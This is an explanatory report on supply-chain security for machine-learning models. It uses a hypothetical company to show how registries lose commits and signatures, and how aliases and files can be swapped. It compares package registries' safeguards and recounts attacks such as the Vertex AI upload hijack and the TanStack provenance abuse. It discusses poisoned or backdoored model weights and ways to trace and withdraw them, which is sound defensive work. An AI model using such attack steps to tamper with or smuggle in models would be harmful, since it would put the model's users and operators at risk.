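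| What data did the team use? | Whatever run 88 recorded | The exact files, if the team kept them and their digests |
| Was version 7 answering customers on 1 December? | Unknown | Unknown without a history of alias changes |

By checking the signature, Northlake could have detected the altered weights on the day of the download, without needing the announcement. The intruder could upload files but couldn't sign as Larkspur, so the check would have failed. A year later, Northlake can still run the check if it has kept model.sig and the digests of the downloaded files, but it has to trust its own record that those were the files it converted.

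Users need a run ID to "trace back exactly how a model was trained", as MLflow's documentation promises, but the ID is optional. Even with the ID, run 88's record wouldn't include the hub's commit unless someone had added it, because the run began with weights that were already on Northlake's machines.

Without the commit, Northlake could compare its weights with those of public models. This would probably confirm that helper-8b was the parent, but it might not show which commit the engineer downloaded, because fine-tuning may have changed the weights more than the intruder did. The registry records only the date of registration, so the team also can't tell from it whether the engineer downloaded the model within the three days.

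The missing records would have taken up almost no storage compared with the model, whose 8 billion weights occupy about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. A SageMaker custom property can hold 256 characters, enough for a full commit hash or a digest. The signature file is longer, so the team would have to store it beside the model and record its digest in the registry entry.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies keep such records. The documentation only describes what a registry can store, and company registries are private, so researchers can't count missing commits in them as Liu and Tsai counted missing conversion settings on Hugging Face. The rarity of pinning in public code is only indirect evidence that few companies keep these records, because a company could request a model by name and still record the commit it received. But teams that don't pin commits seem less likely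 to record them.

### How the commit and signature disappear

The hub had sent the commit hash with each file of helper-8b, but Northlake didn't keep it. MLflow's source field holds the files' current address, in Northlake's own storage, and there is no separate field for the address they came from. The engineer therefore put the original address in the description, but shortened it, leaving out the commit and the namespace. The remaining name doesn't identify the publisher, because anyone can publish a model called helper-8b.

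The full name would have been better but still not enough, because by then it might have pointed to different files or a different owner. Saraf and Balassiano found that even Google's and Microsoft's catalogues offered models whose names strangers could take over.

Northlake may still be able to recover the commit, because Hugging Face's download software puts the commit hash in the path of its cached files. An engineer's laptop might still have those files a year later, but a build job often runs on a temporary machine, and its cache is deleted with the machine.

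SageMaker has a field for the base model, which can hold a name and version from Amazon's own model hub. This could replace the upstream commit for a model that a company obtained there, but would presumably be less useful for one an engineer downloaded directly from Hugging Face.

The signature was lost in the conversion because it covers only Larkspur's original files. Checking the converted folder against model.sig gives an error that looks like evidence of tampering, so an engineer tidying the folder might well delete model.sig.

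To avoid this, Northlake would have had to check the signature before the conversion and then record each step's inputs and outputs.

| Step | Digest of the weights before | Digest of the weights after |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 4d0c…71, in Larkspur's signed list | 4d0c…71 |
| Conversion | 4d0c…71 | a93e…08 |
| Fine-tuning | a93e…08 | 6b17…d5 |
| Registration | 6b17…d5 | 6b17…d5 |

The digest at the end of each row has to match the one at the start of the next. If the conversion row is missing, nothing connects a93e…08 to Larkspur. Each job could record the same information in a signed attestation. The rows don't prove that the conversion was done honestly, but they show which file to convert again to check it.

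### Aliases that people can move

MLflow recommends aliases for deploying models. Northlake's servers request whichever version of support-assistant currently has the alias "production". When version 8 is ready, the team moves the alias to it, and the servers can switch without anyone editing their code. If version 8 turns out to be bad, the team moves the alias back.

The call that moves an alias takes the model's name, the alias and a version number. If the alias already exists, it then points to the new version instead of the old one. The entry for version 7 lists the aliases that point to it now but has no field for earlier ones, so Northlake couldn't use it to find out which version was running on 1 December. Server logs might contain the answer, if they recorded the version number and not just the alias.

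An attacker with permission to move aliases doesn't have to upload anything. They could point "production" to version 3, an old model with a known weakness, exploit it for a few hours and then restore version 7. Every digest and signature would be valid because Northlake made version 3.

Approval doesn't necessarily prevent this. MLflow's documentation gives `validation_status:approved` as an example of a tag, but the call that moves an alias doesn't require one. A company that wants only approved versions in production has to check for approval in its own deployment scripts or restrict who can move the alias.

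SageMaker's approval status has more effect, since a version must be marked Approved before anyone can deploy it. But a script can set the status in the same request that registers the model, so "Approved" doesn't prove that a second person looked at the model. Setting it this way makes sense if automated tests have already passed.

Vertex AI adds an alias called `default`. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* explains that the first version of a model gets this alias automatically and that one version must always have it. A request that doesn't specify a version returns the default one. Google Cloud compares aliases to Git branches, and they have the same weakness as an unpinned request to a hub, because the version they point to can change.

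### Files that change while the entry stays the same

A registry entry often identifies a model's files only by their address. In MLflow, creating an entry and uploading or deleting files are separate operations, so anyone with write access to the storage can replace the weights of, say, version 7 at the same address. The entry's name, number, source and creator stay the same. A server that later restarts loads the new weights and still reports that it is running version 7.

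If the server checks a file against the digest recorded at registration before loading it, it can detect that the file has changed. But if the digest is an MLflow tag and a stolen account can edit both the tag and the storage, the attacker can update the tag to match the new file.

The source address caused a security flaw in MLflow (CVE-2023-1177). In versions before 2.2.1, an attacker who could reach the server could register a model version whose source was a folder on the server's own disk, then download files from that folder through the registry. The flaw didn't by itself let attackers change a model, but servers often hold keys to the company's model storage, and an attacker who found one could have overwritten models without changing their registry entries.

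Files can also change on their way into a registry. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) of Unit 42 described a flaw in Google's Python software for Vertex AI. An attacker with no access to a company's project could divert its model upload and replace the model before Vertex AI read it. The attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the company's project ID, which is often public. When the company deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on the Google systems that served it.

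The attack worked only if the company let Google's software choose the temporary storage for the upload and that default storage did not yet exist in the region. Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the newest at the time of testing. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026, two months before Unit 42 published the details. Companies with an older version need to update to get the complete fix. Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

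A victim would have had little reason to suspect the registry entry, because a real employee had uploaded a real model under the right name. A digest could have revealed the replacement, but only if the team had computed it on its own machine before the upload. Someone who hashed a copy downloaded from Vertex AI afterwards would have recorded the digest of the attacker's model as the reference.

### Accounts that hide the uploader

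When Northlake's script registers a model, the creator field contains the name of the shared account. If twelve engineers can run the script, any of them could have uploaded version 7. SageMaker's field for the last person to change an entry has the same limitation. It also holds only one name, so a harmless correction could overwrite the name of whoever made an earlier, suspicious change.

MLflow can also give a user a temporary web address for uploading a file directly to cloud storage. The server creates the address with its own credentials, so the user doesn't need write access to the storage. The address expires after 15 minutes by default. This is safer than giving every engineer a permanent storage key, but the storage service's log will probably attribute all these uploads to the MLflow server. To identify the uploader, an investigator would need MLflow's own logs from the time of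 the upload, and a year later the company may have deleted them.

Insiders can do damage without breaking into anything, so it is important to know who did what. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern who had interfered with the training of a research project's models. The company said the interference did not affect its commercial products.

A registry entry would be poor protection against this kind of sabotage, because the training run, the account that started it and the resulting file would all be genuine, and the damaged model's digest would match. Individual accounts would still help the company work out who had changed the code or the machines, especially if the insider couldn't also edit the logs.

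### What a shared key can protect

A company might try to protect its stored models by giving all its engineers and servers the same secret key. They can use it to compute an HMAC, a short tag that depends on both the key and the data. For a record M and a key K, the tag is

t = HMAC_K(M).

Someone without K can't produce the right tag for a changed record. But unlike a public key, K lets everyone who can check a tag also create one.

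*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tested the limits of this protection. Modelstamp is a small Python library that saves a record beside each model file, containing the file's SHA-256 digest, its size and the versions of some of the software installed at the time. Users can add an HMAC to the record. The library checks all of this before it loads the model, which matters for pickle files because loading one can run arbitrary code.

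Dhekne tried eight changes and predicted the result of each.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The model file only | Rejected |
| The model file and its unsigned record | Accepted |
| The digest in an unsigned record | Rejected |
| The model's description in an unsigned record | Accepted |
| A signed model and record, replaced by an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| A signed pair, replaced by one signed with an unknown key | Rejected |
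| A signed pair, replaced by someone with the shared key | Accepted |
| A signed pair, replaced by an older signed pair | Accepted |

All eight results matched the predictions. The test checked whether the library works as designed, so four rejections out of eight is not an estimate of the share of attacks it catches. Dhekne used simple Python objects instead of real models, which should not affect the digests or the HMAC.

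The four accepted changes are the more useful results for a company like Northlake. If its records have no HMAC, anyone with write access to the storage can replace a model and its record together. Adding an HMAC stops outsiders, but not the twelve engineers or an intruder who breaks into any server that has the key. The HMAC also wouldn't show which of them made the new tag. Public-key signatures avoid this because a server needs only the public key to check them.

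The older signed pair poses the same problem as an old release with a valid signature on a hub. Somebody could replace version 7's file and record with version 3's and still pass the check, because Modelstamp doesn't track which version is supposed to be current. A registry could track this by storing the expected digest for each version number where people who write to the model storage can't change it.

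Checking a 1 GiB file took a median of 3.3 seconds in Dhekne's benchmark, or about 307 MiB per second. At that speed, checking the 16 GB of support-assistant would take about 50 seconds. The benchmark read each file from a warm cache, so loading from a slow network drive could take longer. Even a few minutes would hardly matter for a server that restarts once a week.

Modelstamp also reports changes to the software packages a model depends on, which file digests don't detect. Such changes can make a model behave differently or fail to load, even though its own bytes are the same. Dhekne saved small models in one software environment and checked them in another, in 14 combinations. Modelstamp reported the relevant package in all ten cases where one had changed, such as an update of scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. It reported no package changes in the other four, including one where six unrelated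 packages had been updated.

A difference in versions doesn't mean the model's answers have changed, and by default Modelstamp only warns the user before loading the model. It also tracks just nine packages, all for conventional machine learning and data analysis. PyTorch isn't among them, so Modelstamp wouldn't report an update to the framework that Northlake most likely uses to run its assistant.

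## What a trustworthy registry would need

Northlake couldn't trace its assistant because its registry let people leave out the commit, replace files at the same address and move aliases without keeping a history. Public hubs have other gaps, such as letting strangers register deleted names. Known mechanisms could close most of these gaps, and registries for ordinary software already use several of them. The table lists seven properties that model hubs and internal registries would need.

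| Property | Mechanism | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reassign a name | The hub locks deleted names for good | A stranger re-creates DentalAI/toothfAIry and receives its users' requests | Good names stay unusable after their owners leave |
| Outsiders can check the publisher's identity | The publisher proves control of a web domain or another account | A squatter registers a company's name | Publishers need a domain or account, and the hub has to recheck it |
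| Versions never change | The hub freezes each release and identifies it by a digest | Someone changes the chat template of a version that users have already reviewed | Every small correction needs a new release |
| Download tools check signatures by default | The tool rejects files that the expected signer didn't sign | An intruder at the hub alters the weights | Hashing takes time, and a publisher's change of identity causes errors |
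| Releases and transfers are public | The hub adds each one to a transparency log | A model quietly moves to a new owner | Someone has to watch the log |
| Conversions leave a record | The converter signs the digests of the input and output, with the settings | Nobody can connect a compressed model to its original | Converters have to keep the exact settings and calibration data |
| Revocation reaches existing copies | Servers regularly check a signed list of withdrawn digests | A bad model keeps running after the hub removes it | A mistaken entry could stop a working system |

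The hub's operator can do most of the work of locking names, freezing versions and logging transfers. Signatures and conversion records also need publishers' cooperation, which is harder to get.

Some attacks would still work. The people behind Open-OSS could have bought a matching domain and proved they controlled it, and that check would have helped only users who noticed that the domain wasn't openai.com. Mir2k could have released its harmful chat templates as a new version, and anyone who requested the latest version would have received them.

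### Rules at Maven Central, PyPI and npm

Maven Central has the strictest naming rules of the three. According to *Register a Namespace*, from Sonatype, the company that runs it, whoever controls example.com can publish under names that start with com.example. The publisher adds a verification key from Sonatype to the domain's DNS records, which normally only the domain's owner can edit, and Sonatype's system then looks for the key at that exact domain. Publishers without a domain can use an account on GitHub, GitLab, Gitee or Bitbucket, and prove they own it by creating a temporary public repository named after the key.

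Sonatype's *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* argues that someone who controls an organisation's domain or repository host account is very likely allowed to publish for it. Without this check, Sonatype's staff would have to deal with complaints about impostors. On Hugging Face, anyone can register a company's name first, and the real company has to complain afterwards.

However, domains can expire, and a stranger can then buy them. PyPI now checks periodically for expired domains to prevent attacks that exploit this (PyPI, 2025).

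| | Maven Central | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof needed for a name | Control of a domain or code-hosting account | None | None |
| Deletion by the publisher | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed within 72 hours if no other package depends on it, and later only for little-used packages with one owner |
| Reuse of a deleted name | Doesn't normally arise | Possible, unless administrators have blocked the name | Possible, but never with an old version number |
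| Signature or provenance | Signature required | Attestation optional, checked at upload | Provenance optional |

Maven Central normally does not change or remove anything once it is public, according to Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components*. A publisher who finds a mistake has to release a new version. Sonatype's terms for publishers allow exceptions for cases such as material that harms users.

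PyPI is much more permissive. The Hacker News (2024) reported JFrog's estimate that attackers could hijack 22,000 packages by registering their names after deletion. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), an article from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes how this happened to a package called umap. After its owner deleted it, someone else took the name and uploaded a file with the same version number. PyPI blocks the reuse of file names, but the original owner had uploaded only source code and the new owner uploaded a ready-built package, so the file names differed. The package name and version number were therefore not enough to identify the software, but a digest would have been.

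In *PEP 763*, Woodruff and Challande (2024) proposed that PyPI let owners delete most files only during the first 72 hours after upload. They compared 13 registries and found that nine already restricted deletion. They argued that deletion makes it harder for outsiders to investigate an attack, because malware can disappear before anyone has examined it. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after a discussion about whether Python's standards process was the right place to set PyPI's policy, so their argument about the risks remains unanswered. In *Crafting a Package Deletion Policy*, Denbraver (2025) describes never reusing a package name as a best practice.

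A name can also get a new owner without being deleted first. PyPI can transfer an abandoned project to a new maintainer if, among other conditions, the owner can't be reached and hasn't released anything for a year. This keeps useful software maintained, but users who trusted the previous owner should be able to find out about the change. That is a good reason to log transfers publicly.

In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Until then, someone with a stolen upload token could add a malicious file to an old and trusted release. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attacks of this kind. Before making the change, staff checked how many projects relied on late additions. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

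Freezing versions would probably disrupt model publishers more. Ajibode and colleagues found that many of them change weight files without a new version label, which they would have to stop doing. Freezing would still be worth the disruption, because otherwise users can't tell that they have received different weights.

Provenance remains optional on both PyPI and npm. PyPI rejects attestations it can't verify, because many older signatures on the site could not be verified (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, 17% of uploads included an attestation. A model hub could adopt the same check without requiring anyone to sign, and publishers would then learn about a broken signature before their users did.

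### Three levels of maturity

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, describes how organisations can adopt these measures in stages, with three levels of maturity. People from Google, Nvidia and Thomson Reuters edited the paper. For Northlake, the three levels would mean the following.

| Level | What the signatures cover | What Northlake would know |
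|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files and the identity of their creator | Larkspur released these exact files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The links between a model and what it was built from | support-assistant, version 7, descends from Larkspur's release |
| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Detailed records that programs can check automatically | Whether version 7 meets the company's rules, for example on training data |

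Level 1 would have exposed the altered weights at download if someone had checked the signature. A year later, Northlake needed level 2 to connect its own model to the affected commit. Level 3 is useful mainly to organisations with too many models to check by hand.

CoSAI recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by a particular person or organisation. Users first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature. If the claim proves false, they can stop trusting that signer. This gives an established company a strong reason to be honest, but it hardly deters someone who can quickly open a new account.

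### Admitting a model to an internal registry

A company can protect itself before the hubs change anything by deciding how models enter its own registry. Suppose Northlake wants to admit two public models. Larkspur signs helper-8b, but Fenwick/translate-2b, another imaginary model, is unsigned, like most models on Hugging Face.

| Step | Signed: Larkspur/helper-8b | Unsigned: Fenwick/translate-2b |
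|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the name to a commit | Note the full hash and investigate any redirect | The same, and look for a link to the account on Fenwick's own website |
| 2. Fetch | Download that commit into isolated storage and compute the digest of every file | The same |
| 3. Verify the signer and digests | Check the signature against the identity that Northlake has on file for Larkspur | Compare the digests with an independent copy, if there is one |
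| 4. Scan | Scan all files and read the chat template | The same, and reject pickle files and bundled code |
| 5. Record the origin | Save the full name, commit, digests, signer and date | The same, with "publisher signature: none" |
| 6. Sign again internally | Sign the files and the record with Northlake's identity | The same |
| 7. Approve | A second person approves the exact digest | A second person also accepts the missing signature, perhaps only for certain uses |
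| 8. Verify at deployment | The server checks Northlake's signature, the approval and the list of withdrawn models | The same |

For translate-2b, step 3 is the weak point. An independent copy could come from another hub, or from a colleague who downloaded the model months ago. Matching digests would make it less likely that someone had altered Northlake's copy, but they wouldn't identify the publisher. If there is no other copy, Northlake has to trust the hub for this one download. After that, Northlake's own signature protects the files, so a later intruder at the hub can't change what Northlake's servers run.

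An engineer who later sees that translate-2b is "signed" may mistake that internal signature for Fenwick's. The record should therefore state that the publisher's signature is missing, instead of leaving the field blank.

If Larkspur has signed all its earlier releases and a new one has no signature, Northlake should stop and ask Larkspur, because an intruder may have deleted the signature file. Northlake should do the same if a signature is present but fails the check.

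CoSAI advises companies to check a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. It also advises them to write a deployment policy that lists the signers they accept. The policy can include rules on matters that signatures don't address, such as a ban on pickle files. Because companies will often receive models with fewer records than their policy requires, CoSAI recommends fallbacks that keep whatever checks are still possible.

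If Northlake converts or fine-tunes an admitted model, the result should go through steps 4 to 8 as a new model, with the digests of its inputs and outputs in the record.

Waiting before admitting a new release is another easy precaution, and it also works for unsigned models. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a post by a Node.js maintainer, recommends it after an attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. A malicious version of Axios got into OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates. OpenAI's build job had used a movable tag instead of a fixed commit and had set no minimum age for new packages.

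How long to wait before adopting a new release is a matter of judgement. In 2025 PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, which suggests that waiting a few days would avoid many bad releases. But those times start when someone reports the malware, and a hidden backdoor in a model could go unreported for months. Waiting also delays corrections, so the company needs a faster route for urgent ones.

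### Finding every affected deployment

Suppose Larkspur announces in 2027 that someone poisoned the training data of helper-8b. Larkspur's signature on the weights is genuine, so checking it again won't help. Larkspur publishes the digest of the affected weights, 4d0c…71, and Northlake searches its conversion and training records for that digest.

| Input | What Northlake did | Output | Name in the registry |
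|---|---|---|---|
| 4d0c…71 | Converted to Safetensors | a93e…08 | None |
| a93e…08 | Fine-tuned on support chats | 6b17…d5 | support-assistant, version 7 |
| a93e…08 | Fine-tuned on invoices | f25a…b0 | invoice-reader, version 2 |
| 6b17…d5 | Compressed for phones | 18ce…4f | pocket-assistant, version 1 |

The search starts with the published digest and repeatedly adds whatever came out of a step that used a digest already found:

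A₀ = {4d0c…71}

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ {outputs of all steps with an input in Aₙ}

The search finds a93e…08 in the first round, 6b17…d5 and f25a…b0 in the second, and 18ce…4f in the third. It ends after the fourth round, which finds nothing new. Northlake then looks up the five digests in its deployment log, which should record the digest each server loaded and when the server started and stopped using it.

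| Server | Digest loaded | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Support website | 6b17…d5 | 20 September 2025 to 3 February 2026 |
| Accounts department | f25a…b0 | Since 11 January 2026 |
| Mobile app | 18ce…4f | Since 2 March 2026 |

Two systems need attention now. The third no longer runs an affected model, but Northlake may want to review the answers it gave before February. A search for "helper-8b" would probably have found version 7, because an engineer happened to mention that name in the description, but it could easily have missed the invoice reader and the mobile app.

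The search finds descendants, but they may not have inherited the fault. Fine-tuning could have weakened a backdoor, so Northlake still has to test each model or replace it as a precaution. The search also can't find a copy that an engineer converted on a laptop without recording it, so servers should refuse to load any model without an internal signature.

CoSAI suggests computing one digest for a whole model from the digests of its files, so that other documents can refer to the model easily. The registry should also keep each file's digest for incident searches. Correcting a typo in the model card would change the whole model's digest, so a search for that digest alone would miss a copy with the same weights but a different model card.

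### Withdrawing a model that people already have

Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove the copies already on users' servers, and may not stop new downloads. A CERT.at researcher published a test package, added it to a project and then deleted it from PyPI's test site. One of four installation tools still installed it, because the project's lock file, a list of exact dependencies, linked directly to the package file, which PyPI had kept. The last legitimate version of umap was downloaded more than 1,000 times in early 2026, after its owner had deleted it.

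Software registries also have milder measures than deletion. A release that its owner has "yanked" from PyPI stays available, but installers ignore it unless a user asks for that exact version. npm lets owners deprecate a package, which warns users whenever they download it. Both measures suit an outdated model but are not enough for a malicious one, since even a yanked release remains available to users who pinned it, who are often the most careful.

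A withdrawal therefore has to reach the software that loads the model. The publisher or hub could sign a list of withdrawn digests, with the date and reason for each. Northlake's servers would fetch the list every day and check it before loading a model. The list should expire after a short time, as in The Update Framework, so that an attacker can't hide a new entry by supplying an old list. Northlake would add the digests of its own derived models, which Larkspur doesn't know about.

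The company also has to decide what a server should do when it can't get a current list. Refusing to load anything is safer against attackers, but a network failure could then shut down a hospital's systems. A hospital might reasonably keep running the model it already has and alert a person. For a model that can send payments, stopping is probably better.

Attackers can still avoid a match by changing one byte, so hubs would need scanners as well. Hubs should also keep evidence of what they remove. Denbraver suggests a list of deleted packages for audits, and CERT.at's article argues for keeping malware available to researchers where users won't download it by accident.

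### Small and anonymous publishers

Many useful models come from individuals who publish in their spare time, and some might stop if hubs demanded too much paperwork. But signing needn't be difficult. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically and have no keys to manage. Signing also doesn't require a powerful computer. Meiklejohn and colleagues used less than 700 MB of memory to sign even the largest Llama model.

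However, stricter build rules could exclude people. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, packages get provenance only if their publishers build them on cloud machines through a supported service, currently GitHub Actions or GitLab. Someone who trains a model on a home computer couldn't meet an equivalent rule. They could upload the finished weights through a cloud job, but the record would describe only the upload. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, also warns that automated publishing adds risks, and favours manual releases for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers.

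Reserved names raise a question of fairness. One participant in a discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal to let organisations reserve name prefixes on PyPI, objected to "placing corporations into a tier above volunteers" and to the extra work for administrators. *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), a related proposal for PyPI's policy, is still a draft. Hugging Face avoids part of the fairness problem because every user already has a namespace. It could ask for proof of domain ownership only from organisations that want to use a company's name.

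Proof of identity doesn't have to reveal a legal name. Maven Central accepts a GitHub account, which can belong to someone known only by a pseudonym. Users can tell that the same account made ten releases over three years without learning who owns it. But a transparency log is permanent, so a publisher who signs with a personal email address can't remove the address later. Hubs that sign automatically should use the account name instead and warn publishers about what will become public.

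Requiring legal names would do more harm than good, because it would drive away honest people with reasons for privacy, while criminals could use stolen identities. Companies that don't want models from anonymous publishers can exclude them in their own deployment policies.

### Dependence on a few identity providers

Sigstore and trusted publishing rely on companies such as GitHub, Google and Microsoft to confirm a publisher's identity. If GitHub closes a publisher's account, the publisher can't sign the next release with the same identity, and users who check signatures will get an error. A mistake at one of these companies could also affect thousands of publishers at once.

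Adding more providers is slow. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains in guidance for package registries that each provider needs its own implementation, because providers describe their build jobs differently and sometimes change the descriptions with little warning. PyPI nevertheless added support in 2025 for self-hosted GitLab servers and for organisations' own identity services.

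Publishers who don't want to depend on these companies can sign in the OMS format with their own key, though they then have to keep it safe. A publisher could also announce two signing identities in advance, so that losing one account doesn't interrupt its releases. Maven Central spreads the risk differently, by relying on the domain name system. All of these arrangements require trusting somebody, but if publishers can choose among them, one company's failure needn't interrupt every publisher's releases.

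### False confidence in a badge

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework of that name, describes how the attackers managed this:

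1. They proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the trusted project's privileges.
2. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release job also used.
3. When the release job ran, the planted code copied an identity token from its memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

A user who checked whether the malicious packages came from the expected build job would have found that they did. SLSA's third level requires builds to be isolated from each other, which would have prevented the altered cache, but npm's provenance reaches only the second level. Both jobs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for releases from failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

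The Axios attackers tricked the maintainer into installing malware and took over a logged-in browser session. The attack didn't involve the build job. Adventures in Nodeland argues that provenance is "worse than useless" in such cases, because it makes a malicious package look credible. It proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve releases of the most popular packages.

Provenance stops impostors who don't control the real project and helps investigators find out which job produced a bad file, so calling it "worse than useless" goes too far. But the criticism applies well to a badge that just says "verified". A more useful label would show what the hub checked, for example "signed by release@dentalai.example on 4 May 2026; training not verified". Companies also have to keep scanning and testing signed models.

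An independent rebuild gives better evidence than another signature for some attacks. SLSA recommends having other people build the same source on separate machines and compare the results. With models, this is realistic mainly for conversions.

### Whether it is too early

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objections that a standard would be premature while the tools keep changing and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. Their measurements answer the objection about overhead fairly well, at least for signing. The objection about changing tools is still partly valid, because CoSAI prefers OMS but discusses several other formats for listing and signing a model's files, and expects that companies will need software to translate between them.

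Hubs have no technical reason to wait for a standard before they ban reusing deleted names or changing published versions. Both rules work the same way for pickle, Safetensors and any future format. Detailed training records are different because nobody has found a practical way to verify them for large models. A compulsory format for these records could leave publishers filling in fields that nobody can check.

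Waiting for agreement also delays protection. People first discussed PyPI's limit on late files in January 2024. The discussion stalled over the projects the limit might affect, and resumed in March 2026 after attackers had compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI then counted the affected projects and had the rule in place by July, although the formal standard for closing a release was still unfinished.
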